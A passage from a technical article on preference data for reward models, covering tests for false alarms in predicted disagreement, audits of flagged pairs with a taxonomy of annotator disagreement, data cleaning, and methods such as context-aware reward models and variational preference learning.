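High ensemble spread on the same responses also suggests a shortage, but low spread is less informative. *RewardUQ* found that ensembles of small scoring networks on a frozen language model performed much better if that model had already been tuned for reward modelling. If the frozen model is a general-purpose one, the ensemble members may agree because they all lack the same information.

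### Context the model failed to read

A user might mention at the start of a long prompt that she is a nurse, then ask about drug doses several paragraphs later. Annotators prefer a detailed answer for her and a cautious one for a teenager with the same question. A small model that misses the opening treats the two prompts as nearly identical, so their opposite labels widen the spread even though the prompt contains the needed context. Collecting several labels on the flagged pair would reveal the false alarm, because the annotators who judge each prompt agree with one another.

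Training a larger model is another test. *RewardUQ* compared models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the smaller model's predicted preferences clustered closer to 50%. This would be expected if small models miss relevant details, but the evidence is indirect because none of these models output a variance. *RewardUQ* also attributes the diminishing gains from size to overconfidence in larger models. A narrower spread is therefore evidence that the larger model picks up more relevant details only if it also predicts held-out labels better.

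Even then, the larger model may have inferred context that really is missing, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' models did with the labelling objective. A more specific test is to keep the same model and move the overlooked sentence next to the question. If the spread narrows, the information was already in the text.

### High variance in place of a good fit

Training can also produce a wide spread where the model has enough data and could fit it. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit a sine wave with a height of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Ordinary regression fitted the curve within 100,000 updates. A network that also predicted the variance still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates, and gave that part a high variance.

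For an observed value y, the standard loss for such a network is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

and its gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ². A flat line through the sine wave has a typical error of 0.28, so the predicted variance there settles near 0.08. Where the network fits the curve well, the variance is near 0.0001. An error of the same size therefore pulls on the mean 800 times less strongly in the badly fitted region, and the network keeps improving where it is already accurate. In an experiment on predicting how objects move, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected data points were the most important ones, because they recorded physical interactions.

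Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. A β of 0 gives the original loss, and a β of 1 gives the mean the same gradient as ordinary regression. They recommend 0.5, which would reduce the 800-fold difference to about 28-fold.

These experiments used regression, but the loss for preference pairs has a similar weakness. If a model puts two means in the wrong order, 2 apart, and their difference has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 3.78. Raising that standard deviation to 4 cuts the penalty to 1.18 without correcting the order. It also makes the gradient on the means smaller for a given predicted preference, so the model gets a weaker signal to correct them later.

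Jordahn and colleagues later disputed how common the problem is, because they generally did not see it in their experiments. Many existing methods did well when they trained until the mean stopped improving and then recalibrated the variance on held-out data. Without recalibration, the variances shrank almost to zero because the networks had memorised their training targets.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) found that a large network can attribute the same variation to the mean or to noise, depending on how strongly training penalises complexity in each output. Its analysis shows that training must penalise both outputs to have a well-defined solution. Small changes in the penalties could switch the network abruptly from one explanation to the other, and repeated runs differed considerably. An investigator should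 therefore vary the penalties and the random seed, and keep only the flags that persist across these changes.

Some researchers separate learning the mean from learning the variance. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to label, describes a method called Faithful, which stops the variance loss from changing the mean or the shared features. Jordahn and colleagues warn that features learned only for the mean may leave out information needed to predict the variance. They freeze the trained network and use held-out data to learn to predict the variance from its intermediate layers. On most of the molecular properties they tested, this predicted the data better than training both outputs together.

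This approach suits ratings better than preference pairs, because ratings show the error around the mean directly. When annotators split evenly on a pair, an ordinary reward model fits the split by bringing the two mean rewards closer together. Fang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing models trained on vote shares with models trained on majority labels. A variance fitted afterwards might have nothing left to explain, even where annotators are deeply divided.

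### A spread that follows the mean

Preference pairs can produce a strong correlation between predicted mean and spread even when the responses are equally divisive. Fang and colleagues weakened this correlation with anchor labels.

For example, a model might give one prompt's two responses means of 0 and 1, with standard deviations of 1, and another prompt's two responses means of 5 and 10, with standard deviations of 5. For both prompts, the model predicts a 76% preference for the response with the higher mean, because the two prompts' scores differ only in shift and scale. Yet across the four responses, the correlation between mean and standard deviation is 0.89. If the second prompt's means were −10 and −5 instead, the predictions would not change, but the correlation would be −0.91.

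The network's design can add to the effect. Fang and colleagues compute the mean and the variance from the same features, using one linear layer for each. If those features mostly encode quality, the variance can only rise or only fall as quality increases, so the model could not represent annotators who disagree most about middling responses.

A bounded rating scale also links the spread of ratings to their mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance cannot exceed (mean − 1) × (5 − mean), which is 4 for a mean of 3 but only 1.75 for a mean of 4.5. Highly rated responses therefore have less room for spread, whatever their hidden context.

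An investigator can start by plotting spread against mean within each prompt, which removes the effect of shifts that differ between prompts. If spread and mean are still correlated, she should check whether spread predicts label disagreement among responses with similar means.

Fang and colleagues' anchored models passed a related test. The researchers scored each response by a low quantile of its reward, calculated as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and chose the highest-scoring of several responses. Using lower quantiles led to responses that a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, rated more highly. If the spread had been a simple linear function of the mean, a modest penalty would not have changed the ranking. The anchored spread therefore contained some information beyond the mean, but higher ratings from another model don't show that this information concerned human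 disagreement.

### Evidence from images

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (September 2026), Singh and Pakrashi tested whether image classifiers are uncertain about the images people disagree on. They fine-tuned eight models from three families on two data sets. FER+ has 3,572 test images of facial expressions with up to ten human labels each, and CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles with about 51 labels each. For every image, they compared the entropy of the human labels with the models' uncertainty.

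| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human disagreement, single models' entropy | 0.42 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Same, entropy averaged over eight models | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| People divided, models unanimous | 33.5% of images | 50.4% of images |
| People unanimous, models divided | 5.2% of images | 2.6% of images |

The 50.4% overstates the problem, because one dissenting vote among 51 makes an image count as divided. If each annotator independently made a mistake 1% of the time, 40% of clear images would have at least one wrong vote. The correlations are more informative because they reflect how divided people were.

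In most mismatches, people disagreed but the models did not. When the models disagreed, people had also disagreed on 88% of the FER+ images and 85% of the CIFAR-10H images, compared with 72% and 64% of all images. Disagreement among the models was therefore some evidence of human disagreement, but agreement among them gave little assurance that people agreed.

These results carry over most directly to ordinary reward models trained on majority labels and their ensembles. Singh and Pakrashi trained each classifier on one label per image, which gave it no direct information about disagreement, and none of the classifiers had a separate variance output. A distributional reward model trained on every annotator's vote does get that information, so the classifiers' weak correlations don't predict how well its spread will work. They do show that a developer should check any uncertainty measure against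 several human labels per item before relying on it.

### When noise counts as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues include noise and irrational choice in their definition of hidden context, so an annotator's inconsistency is not a false alarm for them. This definition suits their purpose because their result about Borda count holds whatever causes the variation, and a model that predicts people's choices needs to account for their inconsistency too.

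Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this view. If an annotator prefers A in 75% of contexts, they consider this a measurable weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They also address the objection that richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that such models would still not distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from one that depends on how the question was put, though the two need different remedies.

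When developers look for a missing input, it helps to ask whether anyone could record the factor and act on it. Fatigue may look like random error until a developer compares the labels with how long each annotator had been working. She could then shorten shifts or give less weight to late labels. No similar step would help with the greeting rated 10, 50 and 100.

In a harder case from PRISM, an annotator rated the same reply 87 and later 54. The reply was neutral on whether Kanye is a good role model, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. A repeat test would classify this as momentary inconsistency. But much of the variation might disappear if a developer told annotators how to judge neutrality and recorded that instruction.

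### The tests in order of cost

The cheapest tests come first and use outputs and labels the investigator already has. The order of the rest depends on how much she pays for labels and computing, and on how many pairs she wants to check.

| Test | What it requires | Sign of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Compare spread with mean, within prompts and among responses of similar quality | Existing outputs and labels | Wider spreads don't go with more disagreement |
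| Read the individual votes on flagged pairs | Existing labels from several annotators | Annotators agree, or mostly call a tie |
| Move an overlooked sentence next to the question | Scoring the flagged prompts again | The spread narrows |
| Compare with ensemble spread | Several small networks on one model | The ensemble members disagree about the same responses |
| Change the seed, the penalties and the amount of data | Several training runs | The flags change, or the spread shrinks as data grows |
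| Offer "no preference" and add a clearly worse rival | A few new labels per pair | Annotators call a tie, and each response nearly always beats the rival |
| Repeat the question days later in a random order | New labels from returning annotators | Annotators contradict themselves about as often as each other |
| Train a larger model | One expensive training run | The spread narrows and held-out predictions improve, unless the model has inferred the missing context |

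## Auditing the flagged data

When a wide spread survives the tests for false alarms, the investigator still doesn't know what is missing. The detector outputs a number, and somebody has to read the pairs to find out why people disagree about them. An audit can get from the number to a named cause in six steps:

1. Rank the pairs by the detector's score and choose a cut-off.
2. Draw a random sample from the pairs above the cut-off and another from the pairs below it.
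3. Shuffle the two samples together and hide the scores and the votes from the reviewers.
4. Have at least two reviewers independently list the reasons why annotators might disagree about each pair.
5. Compare how often each reason appears in the two samples, and form a hypothesis about the missing factor.
6. Give some of the pairs to new annotators, state the factor to them, and check whether they agree more.

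The audit needs unflagged pairs for comparison because most pairs of responses differ in several ways. If 40 of 100 flagged pairs differ in length, length may explain the flags, or it may differ just as often in unflagged pairs. Hiding the scores keeps reviewers from learning which pairs the detector flagged, since a reviewer who knows a pair was flagged may keep looking until she finds a reason. Hiding the votes keeps her from starting with the winning response and looking for a reason it won.

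### Ten causes of disagreement

Reviewers need a common list of causes. Zhang and colleagues developed one from 100 diverging pairs in each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It has ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Where the missing factor usually lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Responses follow different readings of the request | 20% | 22% | Prompt |
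| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Annotator |
| | Format | 20% | 32% | Annotator |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Annotator |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Prompt or annotator |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Instructions |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Instructions |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Instructions |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Instructions |
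| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% | Response |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. The frequencies depend on which prompts a data set contains. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes about safety appear in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2.

The last column is an inference from the descriptions of the causes. In the underspecified class, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One response describes the server's virtues and the other displays a command prompt. The user didn't specify what they wanted, so the annotators had to guess, and each annotator's guess is the hidden context behind their vote.

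Preferences about style mostly depend on the annotator's taste. Complexity is an exception, because the right technical level for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on what the user already knows. Annotators apply their own standards to refusals because the instructions often leave open when and how a chatbot should refuse. Errors, unlike the other categories, are already present in the response the reward model receives. Annotators disagree about them because some miss the mistake or consider it minor, and the remedy is to check the facts.

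Three of the researchers coded another 50 pairs from each data set to measure their agreement. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This version of κ counts two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's α, which here gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Agreement was well above chance, but two coders would often name different causes for the same pair. These disagreements make differences between flagged and unflagged samples harder to detect, so an audit needs more pairs than it would with perfect coders.

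Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, but they coded only pairs on which annotators disagreed. A coder can see that one response is longer, but not whether the length changed anyone's vote. Coding some pairs on which annotators agreed would have settled this. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would explain little of the disagreement.

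### The WildBench audit

Zhang and colleagues also used their five-level rating classifier to audit WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to about 1,000 real user prompts. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the classifier predicted the responses to be, averaged over five leading models. They then read the top 50, looking for two causes of disagreement. They found disputes over whether to comply or refuse in 21 prompts (42%) and underspecified tasks in 8 (16%).

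The prompt with the highest score asked for details about a person in a linked photograph, including an estimate of their height. Another of the top three asked for the solution to an integral in a linked image. One model claimed to see the integral, and another explained that it couldn't view images.

The WildBench judge preferred the complying response in all 21 disputes. In six of the underspecified cases, one of the models asked the user to clarify, and that response lost in five of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such prompts from benchmarks, because the judge penalises models for reasonable policies. Their other tests also suggest that a language model shouldn't replace the human reviewers in an audit. A judge with the instructions used for Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses, picked a winner about as often on MultiPref's diverging pairs (74%) as on pairs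 with an agreed winner (73%).

Zhang and colleagues did not code a random group of prompts for comparison. They print the three prompts with the lowest scores, which concern walkable cities, an unhappy student and careers in mining engineering. Three prompts from the opposite end of the ranking can't show how common refusals or unclear requests are in the rest of WildBench.

Refusals could easily be common there. If each of five models independently refused 10% of prompts, 41% of prompts would have both a refusal and a response that complies. Real models tend to refuse the same prompts, which would lower this figure, but 42% may not be unusual when each prompt has five responses.

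The underspecified tasks have a similar problem, because they may be no more common among the flagged prompts than in other data. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five other data sets used for benchmarking. GPT-4o labelled 18% of them incomplete, meaning that essential information was missing. The definitions differ, but the 16% found among the most divisive WildBench prompts is not clearly higher. The audit therefore shows that the classifier can find prompts worth reading, but not that it finds them more often than random sampling would.

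If the researchers had coded 50 random prompts and found 5 disputes about refusing, the difference of 32 percentage points would have been convincing, with a standard error of 8 points. If they had found 15, the difference would have been 12 points, with a standard error of about 10.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and 50 unflagged ones. They flagged a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The unflagged pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions, while many flagged ones had vague questions, bare greetings, or requests for product descriptions with no data about the products. The paper gives no counts and doesn't say whether the readers knew which pairs were flagged, but the comparison is better evidence that the flags single out unclear prompts than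 a reading of flagged pairs alone.

### Stating the missing factor to new annotators

The audit so far can only suggest a cause. To test it, the investigator gives the same pairs to new annotators and tells them the missing factor. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", she might tell them that the user has hypertension.

Malaviya and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 2,700 human ratings. They wrote the context as follow-up questions and answers about things like the user's expertise or how detailed the response should be. When evaluators received this context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 points among language model judges. The evaluators also less often justified their choices by surface features such as style, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

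The gain in agreement among people is small, and the context may not have caused all of it. Evaluators who received the context had to check whether each response met each stated requirement. A checklist can make people agree more even if its contents have nothing to do with their earlier disagreement. An investigator could control for this by giving another group an equally long checklist of irrelevant facts.

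Relabelling can also mislead because annotators follow instructions. If the instructions say that the user wants a short answer, nearly everyone will choose the shorter response, even if different assumptions about length didn't cause the original split. The investigator should therefore also ask annotators who received no context what they assumed about the user, and check whether those assumptions predict their votes.

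### An illustration with 10,000 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the detector's performance, which matches the earlier estimate for the Kullback–Leibler model on MultiPref. A company has 10,000 preference pairs with one label each, and the detector flags about 1,100 of them. Annotators would strongly disagree about 19% of the flagged pairs and 10% of the other 8,900.

The company can pay for 80 hours of reviewing. If two reviewers each spend six minutes on a pair, this covers 400 pairs, so the investigator draws 200 from the flagged pairs and 200 from the rest. She also buys four new labels for each pair, because one label can't show disagreement.

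In the flagged pairs, the reviewers most often note a difference in length between the responses, but they note it equally often in the unflagged pairs (80 of each). In 35 flagged and 28 unflagged pairs, they note that the best response depends on the reader's expertise. Expertise looks slightly more promising than length, but the difference of 3.5 percentage points has a standard error of 3.6.

The comparison is weak because the detector is weak, so both samples consist mostly of pairs that annotators would agree on, which shrinks any difference between them. The new labels allow a sharper comparison, between the 58 pairs labeled as diverging (38 from the flagged sample and 20 from the other) and the remaining 342. The expertise code appears in 29 of the 58 diverging pairs (50%) and 34 of the 342 others (10%), a difference of 40 points with a standard error of 7. Length differences appear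 in 40% of both groups.

The investigator should still be cautious about the code with the largest difference. If she tests ten unrelated causes at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Relabelling provides an independent test.

She takes the 29 diverging pairs coded for expertise and the 29 that were not, and gives each to 12 new annotators. Four receive no extra information, four learn that the user is a beginner, and four learn that the user is a specialist. This takes 696 labels in addition to the earlier 1,600. Suppose that the annotators vote as follows on the pairs coded for expertise:

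| What the annotators know | Share choosing the simpler response | Chance that two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 55% | 50% |
| The user is a beginner | 85% | 26% |
| The user is a specialist | 20% | 32% |

Stating the user's expertise reduces disagreement from 50% to an average of 29%. On the 29 comparison pairs, disagreement might fall only from 46% to 44%. The group that knows nothing about the user is essential because the investigator chose these pairs for their disagreement, and some of that disagreement would have disappeared on a second measurement anyway.

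The law of total variance gives the share of the split in votes that expertise explains. If half of the users are beginners, 52.5% of the votes go to the simpler response, so the variance of a vote is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249. The average variance within the two informed groups is 0.144. Expertise therefore accounts for 42% of the variance.

Finally, she can check whether expertise explains the original disagreement. If annotators without information assume one type of user or the other, then 54% must be assuming a beginner, since 0.54 × 85% + 0.46 × 20% ≈ 55%. If she asks them, about half should say they imagined a beginner, and these should be the ones who chose the simpler response. If nearly everyone says they imagined a beginner, the hypothesis is wrong even though relabelling reduced disagreement.

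Judging by the samples, the expertise code applies to roughly 190 of the 1,100 flagged pairs (17.5%) and 1,250 of the 8,900 others (14%). Since nearly nine-tenths of the pairs with this code fall below the cut-off, the company should record the user's expertise for the whole data set.

### Denoise, personalise or ask the user

Once the audit has produced a cause, the developer has to decide what to do about it. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule with three actions, based on persistent disagreement (τ) and the share of annotators with no preference (α):

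- If α is above its threshold, ask the user for more information, or abstain.
- If α is low and τ is above its threshold, personalise, which means serving different people differently.
- If both are low, denoise, which means treating the disagreement as random error around one shared preference.

The order matters because a pair with high values of both leads to a question rather than personalisation. In the synthetic test, the rule confused pairs that needed a question with the others when there was no "no preference" option, and it could not tell pairs to denoise from pairs to personalise when there were no repeat labels.

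The two numbers don't identify the cause, however, and the right action may depend on it. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a high τ can reflect stable differences in how annotators interpret the task or the grading standard. If a company's annotators interpret its refusal policy differently, the company should clarify the policy, since personalising the chatbot would give each user a different refusal policy.

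An underspecified prompt can also mislead the rule. Annotators who guess what the user meant and then choose confidently never press "no preference", so α stays low. If each annotator's guess is stable, the rule recommends personalising to the annotator. If the guesses change from day to day, it recommends denoising. The better action in both cases is to ask the user. Combining the measurements with the audit's findings avoids these mistakes:

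| Measurement | Cause found by the audit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low τ, low α | Slips or inattention | Collect more labels and estimate one shared preference |
| Low τ, low α | Readings of the prompt that change between showings | Ask the user |
| High τ, low α | Stable tastes, such as short answers | Personalise |
| High τ, low α | Different readings of the instructions | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
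| High α | Annotators can't tell what the user wants | Ask the user |
| High α | Equally good responses | Record a tie |

### Describing preference data automatically

Reviewers can read a few hundred pairs, but a data set may contain hundreds of thousands. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to automate the reading. It prompts language models to write principles that explain a set of preferences.

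*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method that doesn't require a list of causes in advance. The researchers convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference as a combination of a few features, learns 32 features for the data set, with about four active in each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. The researchers keep a description only if it matches the feature's values on other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

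Annotators had explained their choices in writing for a subset of one data set, Community Alignment. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The high baseline shows that a vague description can match many explanations, though the difference is large.

The method can suggest hidden factors directly when data sets are pooled. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) disliked refusals, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Annotators of HH-RLHF penalised responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on both without a label for the source would lack an important input.

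A feature that half of annotators like and half dislike has no effect on average, so Movva and colleagues also use annotator IDs to estimate how much each feature's effect varies between people. In Community Alignment, the effect of writing paragraphs instead of bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42 on the regression's scale, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This agrees with the frequent disputes about format that Zhang and colleagues found by hand.

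An investigator could use the same features to audit the flagged data by comparing how often each is active in flagged and unflagged pairs. She would probably find differences in style and refusal more easily than the other causes. The method embeds only the responses, so it may miss ambiguity in the prompt. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

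Someone still needs to check a description against the data. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Without that check, the drop might suggest that the annotators cared little about the environment, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning.

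### Deleting pairs instead of explaining them

Many developers use disagreement with reward models to clean their data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined public preference data sets and found that, in most task categories, a noticeable share of the labels disagreed with a reward model's scores. The paper recommends filtering on this basis.

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods by training a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data and scoring its responses with a separate reward model. The most successful method used the votes of six reward models described above. Removing the pairs that a majority of the models disputed worked better than reversing their labels:

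| Data set | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing a label helps only if the annotator chose the wrong response by mistake. It can't repair a vague prompt, and some of the disputed labels were correct. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't measure how many bad pairs a method misses or how many good ones it removes. They also get their scores from another reward model, so they can't tell whether cleaning removed minority views.

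*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports better results from reversing labels. Its filter keeps a label if two reward models both support it and reverses the label otherwise. People who checked the labels agreed with 86% of the kept ones and 92% of the reversed ones. This is strong evidence that the filter follows the prevailing opinion, but not that the original labels were errors. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users would approve of a filter that reversed every low-income student's label. The labels would then be unanimous, leaving no spread to reveal the missing income.

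Deleting labels because an ensemble's members disagree has a different weakness, since those labels may be correct. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compared a five-model ensemble with labels from a single oracle, which were correct by definition. The ensemble matched the oracle on 92% of pairs in the tenth where its members' predictions varied least, but on 59% in the tenth where they varied most. Deleting every label the ensemble contradicted in that last group would remove 41% of its pairs. All of those pairs were correctly labelled, and they were the ones from which the models had most to learn.

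Some filters use "variance" to mean something other than disagreement between people. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary across pairs of responses to one prompt. This variance is high when some responses score clearly above others. Selecting the prompts with the highest variance produced better chatbots than selecting those with the largest reward gaps. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) found that selecting pairs by both quality and variability worked better than selecting by variability alone. Both papers aim to choose useful training data, which doesn't require knowing why a pair is variable.

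Deleting the pairs with the widest spread lowers the average spread and raises the explained share r², so the developer appears to have found the missing factor. But users will keep sending the kinds of prompt she deleted, and the reward model will score the responses with less evidence than before. Adding the user's expertise as an input would instead let the model score responses differently for beginners and specialists.

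Deletion also prevents later audits. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, the kind that Zhang and colleagues needed for their taxonomy. Some pairs are worth removing, such as a greeting where nobody has a real preference between the responses. Developers should store removed pairs separately, with every vote and the reason for removal, so that people can test new hypotheses on them.

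## Giving the reward model the missing context

An audit might suggest that annotators disagree about some explanations because they imagine readers with different levels of expertise. The developer can then record the intended reader's expertise with each preference pair and retrain the reward model on it. Other factors, such as a user's tastes, are hard to record, but a model can estimate them from the user's earlier choices. Either way, the developer needs to check that the new input explains the disagreement and hasn't just made the model more flexible. If she can't find a suitable input, she can still give lower scores to responses whose predicted rewards have a wide spread.

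### Recording the factor

The simplest design is to add the factor to the prompt as text, such as a line saying that the reader is a beginner. The reward model needs no new parts, and the developer can add a labelling objective, a version of the instructions or a user's answer to a clarifying question in the same way. If the factor has only a few values, they can also train a separate reward model for each one.

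Results on HH-RLHF suggest how much adding the missing context could help. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness labels picked the more helpful response in 72.6% of test pairs, compared with 68.2% for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with no input indicating which objective applied. Some of the gap may come from the GPT-3.5 labels in the combined data.

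In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models use written context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends entirely on the context. In one example, a student requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay on vitamins and history is better if she is taking a nutrition class, but the essay on sales is better if she is entering a business competition. The context is either a short criterion or a longer scenario like these. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

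The researchers fine-tuned a reward model with 7 billion parameters, based on the language model Mistral, on about 34,000 examples from this data set and another called UltraFeedback. They then compared it with the original model:

| Test data | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Fine-tuned model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples with a criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
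| New examples with a scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The first two rows make the fine-tuned model look better than it is because it trained on examples from the same source. Multifaceted Bench comes from other researchers, so 78.7% is a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar contexts. On Preference Bench, one response is usually better in any context, so providing the context helps little.

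A model can also ignore the context it receives. Pitis and colleagues told reward models to rate responses at random, so the ratings of a model that followed the instruction would match people's choices half the time. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the original Mistral model's ratings still matched 66.7% of the choices, and the fine-tuned model's matched 53.5%. If adding a factor doesn't improve a model's predictions, the developer should change the factor's value in some prompts, for example from "beginner" to "specialist", and check whether the scores change. If they don't, the model is ignoring the factor, and the result doesn't show whether the factor matters.

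### How much context to add

A model that uses context can go wrong by misjudging the responses or by assuming the wrong context. Pitis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let Δ(c) be the true difference in utility between two responses in the true context c, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate. If the model assumes that the context is ĉ, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

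The first term on the right is the error the model would make given the right context, and the second is the extra error from using the wrong one. Suppose a simpler explanation is worth 1.7 more than a technical one to beginners, and the model estimates 1.5 for beginners and −1.4 for specialists. If it treats a beginner as a specialist, the two terms are 0.2 and 2.9. Nearly all of the error comes from the wrong context, so a better estimate for beginners would hardly help.

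More detailed context reduces the first term but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could state which response is better. Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as answering the original question. A developer should look for a factor that is easy to record and affects many pairs, such as the reader's expertise.

Pitis and colleagues suggest that once a model can score a response in each context, a developer could average those scores, weighted by each context's probability, to get the response's expected utility. But the scores must be on the same scale in every context, and choices alone don't establish that scale. In the Pell Grant example, recording income lets the chatbot serve each group well, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should show a student whose income is unknown.

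### Inferring a user's context from her choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) estimates the missing context from a few choices by the same user. As *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes it, the method has four steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network called an encoder reads several pairs that the user has judged, along with her choices, and combines them.
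3. The encoder outputs a normal distribution for a latent variable, *z*, which is a list of numbers standing for the user's hidden context.
4. The method draws a value of *z* from this distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new response. Another network then outputs the reward.

Training maximises the average of

log P(choice | z) − KL( q(z | other choices) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards the model for predicting the user's choice. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution over *z* for this user, p is a fixed starting distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This term penalizes differences between q and p, so the encoder moves *z* away from the starting distribution only when that improves predictions. The only extra data VPL needs is several labels from each annotator and an ID that links them.

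The text experiments with VPL use simulated users. In one data set, two users rank four kinds of pet and disagree about the middle two. In the others, each user prefers the response that UltraFeedback scores higher on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Simulated users | Language model | Ordinary reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pet owners, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
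| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, one attribute each | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The gains would be smaller on ordinary data. The researchers removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all the users agreed, so a model that didn't know the user could do little better than guess. If users disagreed on only a fifth of the pairs, raising accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 75% would raise overall accuracy by 5 points.

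VPL still beat the other models when 25% of the choices its encoder reads were flipped, but with 50% flipped it was no better than the ordinary reward model. Choices flipped at random half the time contain no information about the user, so VPL's advantage must have come from the information in the choices and not from its larger network.

Pitis and colleagues tried inferring the context as text. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of a user from some of her choices, and they gave the profile to their fine-tuned reward model. The model's average accuracy for five invented users was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the users' real profiles. An investigator can also read a written profile and check whether it is right.

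A user's first few choices may reveal little about her preferences, and a wrong guess could be worse than none. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a mechanism that makes the latent variable affect the reward more when her choices give clear evidence of her preferences and less when they don't.

### Mixtures and sets of reward models

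A mixture of reward models assumes that each annotator belongs to one of a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. The developer doesn't know which annotators belong to which group, so training alternates between estimating each annotator's group from her labels and fitting the groups' models to those labels.

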